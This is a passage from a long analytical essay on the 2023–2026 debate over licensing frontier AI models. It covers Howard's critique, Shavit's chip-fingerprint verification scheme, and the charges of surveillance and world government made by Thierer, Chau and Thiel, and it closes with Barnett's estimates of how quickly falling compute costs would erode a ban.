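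Howard also described strong pressures toward concentration unrelated to licensing. Google makes its own AI chips, has more data than anyone else and collects more from each product it sells. A license would add to that advantage, but Howard didn't estimate how much. Supporters of licensing were no more precise. On the day Howard's essay appeared, Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that Senator Blumenthal thought there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but he didn't say what it was.

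### Regulating use instead of training

Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with a model. Someone who causes harm with a general-purpose tool is liable for it, while the toolmaker usually isn't unless it was negligent. He supported the draft European AI Act's rules for high-risk applications. He also supported disclosures about how a model was made, which he compared to nutrition labels. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to say so, and the riskiest connections would need an audit first. He thought that securing every laboratory DNA printer that could produce a dangerous germ would be a big job, but a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

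He also thought there was time, citing a forecast of less than a 1 percent chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. Three years of rapid progress have made that estimate hard to defend.

Howard argued against regulating training because a model only turns some numbers into other numbers. It cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, he reasoned, so developing it cannot be harmful. Anderljung and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument by pointing out that a model could be stolen or used inside the company. Howard could reply that a thief or an employee is also a user. But a liability rule does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist who expects to die, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models whose possible harms were too serious to put right afterwards.

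The two sides agreed on more than the essay's tone suggests. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that rules on use could deal with many of the problems, and they too wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. The two sides still disagreed about a small class of disasters for which punishment would come too late. Howard's best argument was that licensing would not prevent these disasters either, since the people most likely to cause them would steal a model or train one illegally.

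### Shavit's paper and Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Howard supported his claim about surveillance with a paper by Yonadav Shavit, the Harvard researcher who had co-written the white paper and helped Howard with his criticism. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system for checking whether anyone had broken agreed rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The specialized chips in data centers would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Their owner would keep a record of each training run, and a registry would show who owned which chips. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and rerun parts of the recorded training on a neutral computer cluster to check for the same fingerprints. They would not see the company's data or model.

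Inspectors have to check more chips to catch a smaller secret run. If a forbidden run used a share *q* of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each of them, the chance that a random sample of *s* chips would miss all of them is (1 − *q*)^*s*. A sample of 45 chips would have about a 90 percent chance of exposing a run that used 5 percent of the chips. For the same chance of exposing a run that used 1 percent, the inspectors would need a sample of 230.

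Shavit left personal computers out of the system. Howard quoted him as saying that exhaustive enforcement of "such rules" in hardware would require policing individuals' use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". In Howard's essay the quotation follows a passage about restrictions on training, so readers will assume that "such rules" means those restrictions. Shavit was referring to laws against the misuse of existing models. He gave the intrusion into people's homes as his reason for regulating training instead, since large training runs take place in a limited number of big data centers. Howard made this look like an admission that controlling training requires the surveillance Shavit wanted to avoid. Howard also made a real argument of his own, that home computers linked over the internet would make such policing necessary for training as well,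 but the quotation doesn't support it.

Howard would have found better evidence in Shavit's appendix, where Shavit accepted that authorities might have to extend enforcement to smaller quantities of specialized chips as chips and methods improved. In 2023, a leading data-center chip could exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for a top gaming card, which is one reason large-scale training on gaming cards was slow and expensive. If criminals overcame this obstacle, Shavit thought regulators might look for hidden data centers, control fast network switches, or perhaps fit consumer chips with similar monitoring. He objected on ethical grounds to policing home computers, but his system could exempt them only because they were poor at training large models.

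Howard also cited Yudkowsky. He brought up the airstrikes discussed in Yudkowsky's TIME article, and in the next sentence said that bombing and surveillance were the only way to enforce what the white paper proposed. But Yudkowsky wanted to stop every large training run on Earth, and a single exception could have defeated his purpose. In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies to test their models and, in some cases, to ask permission. Such rules can do some good even if some people evade them, as drug licensing does even though smugglers sell unapproved pills. To discourage companies from moving abroad, they suggested applying the rules to any model that people in a country could use, since few companies would give up a large market. To get other governments to cooperate, they mentioned trade agreements and subsidized access to AI in return for help in controlling dangerous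 models.

They had also considered the situation Howard described. If millions of people could build frontier models, they wrote, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses than into stopping them. This is close to Howard's own policy and hard to reconcile with his claim that their plan led to the surveillance of all computers.

His claim is more plausible, however, as a prediction about governments. An agency that has licensed AI models for years may not stand aside when training becomes cheap, especially if it believes that a single model could start a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned of part of this danger, "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually widen their definition of a dangerous capability.

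### A reply from one of the authors

Cullen O'Keefe, who was at OpenAI when he helped lead the white paper, answered Howard's criticism in an online discussion in 2025. He said the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points on page 31. Several of the authors had written about concentrated power before, and O'Keefe's own first major publication in the field was about the risk that AGI would centralize power. He thought Howard had made the debate more heated by comparing licensing to the Counter-Enlightenment and to "elite panic", a sociologists' term for the fear among the powerful that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster. He also thought Howard was angry because he found licensing morally outrageous, and that a politer paper would not have changed that. But O'Keefe agreed that the paper should have said more about centralization. He thought Howard's essay had done good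 overall, and often cited it.

His opponent in the discussion, who had come to sympathize with Howard, replied that one mention on page 31 was not enough for someone who regards centralized power as the main problem. He had listened again to parts of a 2023 webinar with Howard and two of the authors, and this time found the authors' answers unconvincing. He also thought that the degree of anger was not inevitable, and that safety researchers might have found allies among the open-source developers.

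The white paper supports O'Keefe on the narrow point, since Anderljung and colleagues did warn that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies, that regulators dependent on industry experts might favor the industry, and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse their control over AI. Howard had called unequal access a "gaping problem" that the paper failed to address, and added in a footnote that he had not seen it mentioned anywhere. He had studied pre-release versions, which may have differed from the published paper.

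"Frontier AI Regulation" recommended that governments prevent abuses of market dominance and support wide access to AI systems "deemed to be low risk". But this does not answer Howard's complaint that the public would get only the systems that somebody had judged safe, while insiders kept the rest. The paper also discussed the abuse of government power, but left open where the authority should sit and what checks it would need. O'Keefe was right that the paper had acknowledged the problem, but Howard was right that it did little to address it.

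O'Keefe's best point concerned a possibility Howard had avoided, that AI could turn out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote. When the authors asked Howard at the webinar whether he would still want to publish such a system, he answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. He may be right, but his essay is explicitly about the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, so he needs to say what should happen if he is wrong.

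### Other objections to licensing

Howard borrowed part of his case from *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licensing requirement. The government would then have to watch data centers, and falling costs would force it to watch more of them each year. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 times a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million eight and a half years later. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, could already be trained for less than $1 million. Its developers had used 384 chips for 60 days, which comes to about $800,000 at the lowest cloud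 price Narayanan and Kapoor quoted and $2.3 million at the highest.

They conceded that a threshold covering only the most powerful models might be easier to enforce, but thought it would gain a few years at most. Supporters of licensing might have settled for that. Anderljung and colleagues compared restraint in open release to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. A delay of a few years is useful mainly if people spend it building defenses.

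Narayanan and Kapoor also listed the dangers of leaving AI to a few companies. If thousands of apps run on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected by every employer that uses it. The companies would influence what people can say and what they believe, and would have even more influence over the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor described the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture already under way, though they admitted that open-source AI carried its own risks and needed guardrails.

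Licensing could stop some people from building models and not others. A university or a startup will obey a law that a criminal gang or a foreign army ignores, so licensing could remove the honest competitors and leave the dangerous ones. This answers one critic's objection that licensing can hardly be both unenforceable and a threat to competition, but it assumes that licensing would shut out honest developers and fail to stop any dangerous ones. A license cheap enough for a university would do much less damage to competition, and even an imperfect license might stop a careless company that had no wish to break the law.

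Scholars of regulation had more technical doubts about supporters' frequent comparison of AI licensing to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines after trials. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) found that the comparison fits badly in several places. The product that the regulator would approve is hard to define, and some of the risks can't be expressed as probabilities. Unlike a pill, a model can also change after approval, because customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools.

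These arguments reached a much wider group in October 2023, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures. Some signatories, including people from Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions. Many others did not, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for exposing bias in facial recognition. The signatories wrote that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They also admitted that people can abuse open models and that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release them.

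The statement is milder than Howard's essay, since it accuses nobody of wanting power for themselves and does not mention the surveillance of computers. It is less fair when it attacks the idea that proprietary control is "the only path" to safety, because Anderljung and colleagues had not said that. They supported open release for most models and wanted outside experts to examine the closed ones.

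Mozilla (2024) returned to the subject in March 2024, during the Commerce Department's consultation on open models, which Biden had ordered. With the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, it urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of these models. It also planned to dispute the claim that open models carry "unknown unknown" security risks, a claim similar to the white paper's unexpected capabilities problem.

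### Open-weight models in 2026

The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were closed in December 2026 even without a licensing law, because the companies chose not to release the weights. The best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind. An American law requiring a license to train models would not have applied to their developers, although a rule on which models Americans may use could have kept those models off the US market.

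## How did critics turn this writing into a charge of world government?

Howard based his prediction of global surveillance on what he thought a licensing agency would have to do. Other critics used older writing about world order to argue that safety advocates were leading people toward a world government. Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who had warned of a war on computation, treated Bostrom as a serious policy thinker and argued with him. Brian Chau, a writer on the accelerationist side, read a policy paper as a confession of totalitarian aims. The investor Peter Thiel put the accusation in religious terms, calling Bostrom and Yudkowsky soldiers of the Antichrist.

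### Thierer on Bostrom's "control mechanisms"

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, asked whether anyone could control AI globally, and whether trying might create a bigger danger than the one it addressed. R Street published the study in June 2023. Thierer explained on the blog Technology Liberation Front that he had finished it before OpenAI and Microsoft proposed their plans for regulation. He was responding to the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and, above all, Bostrom.

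Thierer found most proposals for global control of AI vague. Bostrom's were specific, he wrote, and so many discussions pointed back to them that they "could form the groundwork for future regulatory approaches". He then listed five "control mechanisms" that he said Bostrom proposed for "such technologies", by which he meant computing and algorithms:

- keep dangerous information from spreading
- restrict access to the necessary materials, instruments and infrastructure
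- deter wrongdoers by making it likelier that the authorities will catch them
- be more cautious and do more risk assessment
- set up surveillance and enforcement that can stop people from carrying out destructive acts

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) wrote this list about any technology that could devastate civilization, not AI or biotechnology in particular. His example was a homemade atomic bomb. He did not propose the whole list; he introduced it with the words "one could try to" and then explained why the first four measures would not work in general. For example, some people will attack even if they are certain to go to prison, and one careful laboratory doesn't make the others careful. He thought that only surveillance pointed toward a general solution, and that it would not be enough on its own.

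So Thierer made a list of mostly inadequate options look like a program. He and Bostrom disagreed less about the smaller measures than this suggests. Bostrom called restricting access "a great way" to reduce some lesser threats, and Thierer thought restrictions, deterrence and risk assessment might have merit against autonomous weapons.

Elsewhere Thierer distinguished Bostrom from people who wanted to pause AI. He wrote that Bostrom took "a more measured approach" and did not want to halt invention altogether. Bostrom wanted limited restraint under what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he advised against research on enriching uranium with lasers, since a cheaper method would make bombs easier to build, and he wanted better tools for spotting disease outbreaks. Thierer saw the same logic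 in the pause letter, which also aimed to buy time.

Thierer's most serious mistake concerns surveillance. He wrote that Bostrom admitted the massive risks of surveillance but suggested "it is worth the sacrifice to save humanity". He cited an article on the news site Futurism headlined *Professor: Total Surveillance Is the Only Way to Save Humanity*. In the paper, Bostrom gave no overall verdict and warned readers not to take his silence about the objections as a sign that they were weak. Thierer's sentence has some basis in Bostrom's remark that the risk of tyranny "might be worth accepting", but Thierer dropped the "might". He also wrote that a "prominent AI ethicist", meaning Yudkowsky, had suggested airstrikes on data centers, "potentially even with nuclear weapons", although Yudkowsky had asked governments to risk a nuclear war, not to start one.

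In the study, Thierer said only that Bostrom's list could shape real proposals, but in his post on Technology Liberation Front he said the five mechanisms "have started having real-world influence". The examples in the study are the pause letter and a list of policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Thierer described Muehlhauser's list as a plan for tracking computers, with "backdoors for government data access". He did not show that either text drew on Bostrom's five measures. Governments were using such measures half a century before Bostrom's paper appeared, when they restricted uranium and sent inspectors to nuclear plants, and an official who had never heard of him would probably think of the same tools. Bostrom's influence on how safety advocates thought about catastrophe is much easier to establish than his influence on any particular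 rule.

Thierer called the wish to play safe "well-intentioned" and did not accuse anyone of wanting power. He made a version of the enforcement charge, that global control would be both unworkable and repressive. He asked who would set up, pay for and run a worldwide surveillance system, and doubted that the United Nations could persuade every government to admit one. States also cheat on treaties they have signed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began developing them in secret on a massive scale. Monitoring would also hurt honest scientists. Harmless and harmful work in robotics rests on the same basic science, so monitors would have to watch all of it, and researchers who feared for their trade secrets might abandon useful projects.

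These two objections are in tension, because if governments would never agree to a global panopticon, people are not in much danger of living under one. Thierer's worry makes more sense as a claim about a partial system, in which the countries that joined would watch their own people while the dangerous projects moved elsewhere. That is a serious objection, but it describes a failed treaty and several repressive states rather than a world government.

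To make the point about repression, Thierer quoted Maxwell Tabarrok's sentence "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." Tabarrok had published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main website for internal debate. Thierer's best line against world surveillance therefore came from within the movement that Chau and Thiel would accuse of wanting or enabling it.

### Chau's reading of the white paper

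Bostrom had at least written about surveillance, but Chau found totalitarianism in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard had criticized. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a 2023 article for his newsletter From the New World, Chau presented the paper as the work of people close to effective altruism who had independently decided that "total authoritarianism is necessary". He admitted that this sounded like an exaggeration and promised to quote the authors verbatim, mostly in screenshots.

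He replaced the three problems on which the paper bases its case with what he called "an equivalent reading".

| Problem | What Anderljung and colleagues described | Chau's version |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected capabilities | Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do | "ML is easily used to create innovation" |
| Deployment safety | Users get around safeguards, and developers often can't tell harmful requests from innocent ones | "ML is easy to update and build upon" |
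| Proliferation | Others can cheaply copy, steal or imitate a dangerous model | "People have the first amendment right to share ML" |

None of these rewordings means the same as the original. The first leaves out the possibility that a surprising ability is dangerous. The second has almost nothing to do with users who talk a chatbot out of its refusals. In the third, Chau turned a statement about what people can do into one about what they have a right to do, and a thief who copies a company's weights has no such right. The rewordings do contain a reasonable point, which Howard had made without changing anyone's words: the features that make open models dangerous also make them useful, so a rule against the danger will reduce their usefulness.

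Chau also wrote that the authors were "directly advocating for regulatory capture", and pointed to a diagram of how regulators and companies would work together. The authors had warned against capture. A critic could argue that they underestimated the danger or that their plan would have made it worse, but Chau claimed that they wanted capture.

Chau's essay in From the New World ends with a sentence in quotation marks, seemingly from the white paper, declaring that "freedom is the enemy and must be eliminated". The sentence is Chau's own summary, and nothing like it appears in the white paper. Most readers would recognize the sarcasm, but Chau had promised to quote verbatim, and anyone who copied the line from his essay would be spreading an invented quotation.

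Chau's account of the plan was milder than his title. He called it a competent strategy for putting AI companies under government control, and credited it with targeting AI and hardware companies while leaving "normal users" alone. He thought the plan would work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it, but those checks apply to ordinary regulation and would hardly exist under totalitarian rule. His charge of totalitarianism depended on a prediction that the state would capture the companies and then make them censor or attack individuals. He cited social media censorship and civil rights law as precedents but did not work through either.

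Chau's complaint about evidence was better. He wrote that the paper's examples of AI's benefits were real, while its examples of catastrophe were hypothetical. This was largely correct in 2023, since the authors were arguing for rules before the danger arrived. Someone who thinks governments should wait for proof of harm will reject that argument, and Chau could reasonably reject it without attributing totalitarian aims to its authors.

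Little evidence supports the title's claim that "no one disagrees". Chau recalled an exchange at an effective altruism conference in London, and said he had already met people who replied that without totalitarianism "we'll all die". Some safety advocates evidently did think that way, though David Manheim and others did not.

Chau used neither Bostrom's "singleton" nor Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", though both terms would have served Chau's purpose much better than anything in the white paper. Neither appears in Thiel's 2024 interview or in the essays he later published with a coauthor. These critics preferred words that needed no explanation, such as totalitarianism, surveillance and world government. They therefore didn't have to explain that a singleton could be a democracy, but they also left out Yudkowsky's most incriminating idea.

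### Thiel's argument about fear and consent

Thiel cofounded PayPal and the surveillance and data company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. The Hoover Institution (2024), a think tank at Stanford, recorded an interview on October 8 of that year in which he explained to the host, Peter Robinson, how a world state might come about. He started from a gap in two old works of fiction about the rise of the Antichrist, the false savior and tyrant of the last days in Christian tradition. Neither the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov nor the English priest Robert Hugh Benson gave a convincing reason why the whole world would submit. Thiel said the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches that nobody can remember a word of.

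Thiel thought the missing reason emerged in 1945. Readers in 1900 could not imagine a weapon that might end the world, but readers after Hiroshima could, and a 1946 propaganda film presented the choice as "one world or none". He argued that nobody would choose a global surveillance state for its own sake, but people might accept one if they believed the alternative was everybody's death, and the more they feared, the more they would give up. An aspiring world ruler would therefore talk about Armageddon all the time and offer protection from it. Thiel called "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, the Antichrist's slogan. He said there is nothing wrong with peace and safety, but promising them brings far more power now than it would have in 1750.

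He called the thesis speculative. It allows that the people who spread the fear can be sincere and that somebody else can use that fear later. This version of the argument resembles the enforcement charge but adds an explanation of why voters would agree to the enforcement.

Thiel dreaded a world state partly for religious reasons and partly because of taxes. He said that unchecked power would corrupt completely and that "there would be no outside left". He expected very high taxes, as in an East Germany that nobody could leave. Robinson raised the view of Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, that a large government could be good if it followed Christian ethics and left each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel answered that nobody would leave nuclear weapons or the climate to the city of Palo Alto, so power would collect at the top.

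Bostrom had made much the same argument about a bad singleton in 2005, but Thiel did not mention it in the interview and presented Bostrom only as someone who wants world government.

### How Robinson and Thiel quoted Bostrom

Robinson introduced Bostrom by reading from his paper. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says that to "reliably solve" problems of international coordination, the world needs "effective global governance". Robinson left out "reliably" and inserted his own examples, "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats", so a listener could not tell where Bostrom's words stopped. The omission matters because governments have solved some such problems by ordinary treaty, while Bostrom was asking what would work nearly every time, on the assumption that a single failure could be fatal. Robinson still conveyed the main idea, and Bostrom's original sentence is unconditional.

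Thiel departed further from the text. He said Bostrom's argument would require the authorities to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, and therefore to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". But Bostrom had designed his surveillance system for homemade weapons, not for a race between AI developers. Thiel also replaced "governance" with "government". Bostrom defined strong global governance as the ability to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake, even if they have strong reasons to refuse, and separate states would still exist under it. However, an institution that could overrule a great power on a matter of survival would have much of what people usually mean by a world government, so Thiel's word is less unfair than it looks.

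Thiel's other attribution to Bostrom is wrong. According to the Hoover Institution's published transcript, Thiel said Bostrom's solution included forcing people "to not have too diverse a set of views", because diversity leads some scientists to develop things they shouldn't. Bostrom had considered changing people's motives but judged that this held "only limited promise". He was thinking of people who want to commit mass murder, and he doubted that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide would reduce their number enough.

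### "Legionnaires of the Antichrist"

In September and October 2025, Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. They were off the record (Colsy 2026, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*), but recordings leaked. *Reason*'s *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him saying that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". In the second lecture, he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who, in *Reason*'s slightly edited quotation, "argue for world government to stop science".

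Thiel combined the global governance Bostrom wrote about with the research ban Yudkowsky wanted, and attributed the combination to both men, though neither held it. Bostrom opposed stopping science, as Thierer had correctly reported two years earlier. Yudkowsky wanted to stop one kind of research, but through a treaty among existing governments. Thiel was more accurate about Yudkowsky, because a coalition that bombed other countries' data centers would be acting as a world government on that one subject.

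Thiel did not think the Antichrist's legionnaires knew whom they served. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes them as dangerously naive people who help build the institutions a later tyrant would use. So even this accusation, the most extravagant of the three, is not quite the charge about motive.

Thiel and a coauthor, Sam Wolfe, put the theory into print in the Christian magazine *First Things* in late 2025. Their *Voyages to the End of the World* traces the Antichrist through Francis Bacon, *Gulliver's Travels*, the comic *Watchmen* and the Japanese manga *One Piece*. The argument about consent is in the part about *Watchmen*. In the comic, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. According to Thiel and Wolfe, he understands that the way to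 gain power "is to scare us about the future".

The comparison leaves out whether the danger is real, which is the most important question about AI. The billionaire's aliens are a hoax, so his enemies only need to expose him. But if advanced AI might kill everybody, exposing the ambitions of the people who say so would not reduce the danger.

In March 2026, Thiel took his Antichrist lectures to Rome. Winfield (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, described four days of invitation-only talks near the Vatican that had already caused controversy. Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous", according to the headline of *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026). In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit writer Spadaro (2026) thought any response had to begin with Thiel's move from capital to sacred text. Thiel later recalled that a priest who had not attended had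 wondered publicly whether to burn him at the stake for a political heresy "against the liberal consensus".

That recollection opens Thiel's second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his rival Hans Küng, a theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. It doesn't discuss regulation or name Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and it mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Lichtenberg nevertheless presented it in Fortune as a portrait of the Antichrist as a technology and climate regulator. Readers who knew the lectures could connect the essay to AI policy, as Lichtenberg did, though it doesn't make that connection.

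### Replies to Thiel

Many of the replies were about Thiel himself. Lichtenberg pointed out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his companies, and noted his long campaign against regulation on political and economic grounds. *Reason* mentions that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that Palantir's surveillance technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. These are good reasons to be suspicious, but Thiel's argument about fear could be right even if it is convenient for him. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that if the people who want AI rules are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Thierer's criticisms leave room for a better treaty or a narrower law, but it is hard to see what amendment would satisfy someone who regards safety itself as the Antichrist's slogan.

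The theory particularly interested effective altruists because Thiel had said in the 2024 interview that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great philanthropist and "an effective altruist". *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain his reasoning without endorsing it. The secular version is roughly that totalitarian governments often gain power by promising protection from some greater threat, so people should be wary of anyone who demands large sacrifices to counter a threat that isn't that big. In this view, regulating AI would be a very large sacrifice, since AI is almost the only technology still advancing quickly, and a society without growth turns to fighting over what it has.

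This version of the charge depends on the words "isn't really that big". An exaggerated warning can sound the same as an accurate one, so a listener has to judge the danger to tell which it is. Thiel did so in remarks that the post quotes, where he compared AI with the internet of the late 1990s and called it "less than the total transformation of our society". That estimate looks low at the end of 2026, and anyone who rejects it has much less reason to treat safety advocates as alarmists.

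*EA as Antichrist* also disputes Thiel's use of the Bible. On the usual reading of the verse in Thessalonians, the people who say "peace and safety" are complacent, and disaster takes them by surprise. The post compares them with the false prophets in Jeremiah who assured everyone that all was well. Safety advocates would probably say this complacency describes their opponents.

Thiel's claim that nobody else worries about the Antichrist is doubtful too. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, called it untrue and pointed to a small body of scholarship on the *katechon*, the biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back. The secular version of the claim is also doubtful. Thiel told Robinson that people play down the fear of a one-world state because they think it would cure every other danger, but Bostrom had warned of a bad world government in the paper they were discussing,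 and so had Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The years after 1945 offer a test of the argument about consent, because fear of nuclear war was intense and famous people drew the conclusion Thiel expects. First Things quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreeing that there could be no permanent peace without world government. Thierer cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century did unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No world government followed, and governments instead negotiated limited agreements, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which lets inspectors visit nuclear plants. By Thierer's figures, the number of warheads worldwide fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though he thought nobody could say how much of the decline was due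 to treaties.

Thiel's answer is that anticommunism held back a one-world state during the Cold War. But the United States and China are rivals now, so a similar obstacle probably still exists. The episode also counts against Russell and others who thought only a world government could prevent catastrophe, though less heavily, because Bostrom could reply that the world was lucky and that nobody would be here to discuss it otherwise.

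Arms control of this kind is a third possibility between a world state and destruction, and Thiel's critics can fairly ask why he says so little about it. He told Robinson that for people without religious faith the only options were "human self-government or human self-destruction", by which he meant government of the whole world. This is starker than anything Bostrom wrote. Thiel preferred the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to "One world or none?" because both of its answers are plainly bad, which pushes people to look for another. But when Robinson pressed him on what to do, he recommended thinking very hard, and sending people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties. In the San Francisco lectures, according to Reason, he declined to give a "systematic formula". The 2025 essay ends with a Christian who answers "Neither" and prays for new miracles and new technologies,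 and it leaves its "narrow, third way" to be revealed at the end of *One Piece*.

Thiel's general policy is growth. He told the Hoover Institution that new technologies are dangerous but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them", because a stagnant society becomes nastier and more autocratic. That is a reason to accept more risk from technology in general, but it doesn't help decide what to do about a particular invention that could kill everyone, which was the case Bostrom had asked about. Bostrom was more practical. Near the end of his paper, he suggested that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where a disastrous invention seemed most likely, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, and to leave worldwide policing and strong global governance aside at first.

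## Would limits on computing power really require global surveillance?

Bostrom's advice to begin with partial measures is useful only if those measures can stay partial, and some people close to the safety community doubted that they could. Three of them, Matthew Barnett, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, made the fullest version of the charge about enforcement in the September 2023 debate about pausing AI. They asked what it would take to enforce a limit on AI and how that limit would affect the distribution of power, but they did not accuse anyone of wanting power.

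### From cheaper training to a police state

Barnett objected to an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose one, perhaps without intending to. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident grew into a plan to close every plant. Barnett expected an AI pause to be more like Germany's. Nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, so officials who demanded proof might wait indefinitely.

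Barnett argued that a ban that at first applied to a few giant companies would later have to cover small firms, and eventually individuals, because chips get cheaper every year and researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. He thought people might eventually train human-level AI with only 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He based this on an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in its first thirty years.

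A ban would also have to cover every country. A government that stayed out could become enormously rich, and the world's governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where much less money is at stake. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably take a world government, perhaps one that had gone to war with the countries that refused to join. The ban would also need police who could stop researchers from publishing ideas, since much progress in training methods comes from small experiments and shared papers. He used Bostrom's freedom tag to show what such a regime might look like.

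Barnett added that people who wanted a pause did not necessarily want a police state, but he claimed that an indefinite pause would fail without one. He would have accepted one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence in 2023 was too abstract. He was also sympathetic to requiring licenses to deploy powerful systems.

Belrose predicted that if governments tried a pause without global surveillance, illegal labs would rent computers in countries outside the agreement and use them remotely. The least cautious researchers would work from home for foreign companies, and the pausing countries would be tempted to attack the others to keep them from getting too far ahead. She feared that a global pause would lead to tyranny, but she also doubted that governments could achieve one.

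Pope worried more about power than about enforcement. The owner of an AI system can reset it, retrain it and test its obedience in millions of situations, which no employer or dictator can do with people. He expected AI to concentrate power by default, and thought regulation could make this better or worse. A pause on all the leading labs would let others catch up, while a pause on half of them would help the other half. He was especially wary of an approval panel with wide discretion. Political factions would compete to control it, and its staff would have a strong incentive never to admit that anyone had solved the safety problem. He wanted the law to limit such a panel to narrow, objective safety grounds. His warning applies even to a licensing agency that monitors only ten buildings, because officials can abuse a veto without spying on anyone.

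### How quickly would a ban have to spread?

Barnett supposed that an international ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, and asked how long the increase would last. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Undoing a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 halvings, or a little over eight years at two and a half years each.

Better algorithms shorten the wait. Barnett cited an estimate from image recognition that the computation needed for a given result had halved about every nine months, or 1.33 times a year. Adding the 0.4 halvings a year from hardware gives 1.73, which would cancel the tenfold increase in about two years.

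According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023 (with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. For algorithms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a newer estimate, from a 2024 study, of roughly two- to sixfold improvement a year.

| Assumptions | Yearly fall in the cost of an equally capable model | Time to undo a tenfold price rise |
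|---|---|---|
| Barnett in 2023, hardware alone | 1.3-fold | 8.3 years |
| Barnett in 2023, hardware and algorithms | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years |
| Newer hardware figure alone | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms improving 2-fold a year | 3.0-fold | 2.1 years |
| The same, with 3-fold algorithms | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years |
| The same, with 6-fold algorithms | 8.9-fold | 1.1 years |

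The newer estimates mostly support Barnett, and some are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability with progressively less computation, and finds a median reduction of about tenfold a year. But the reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

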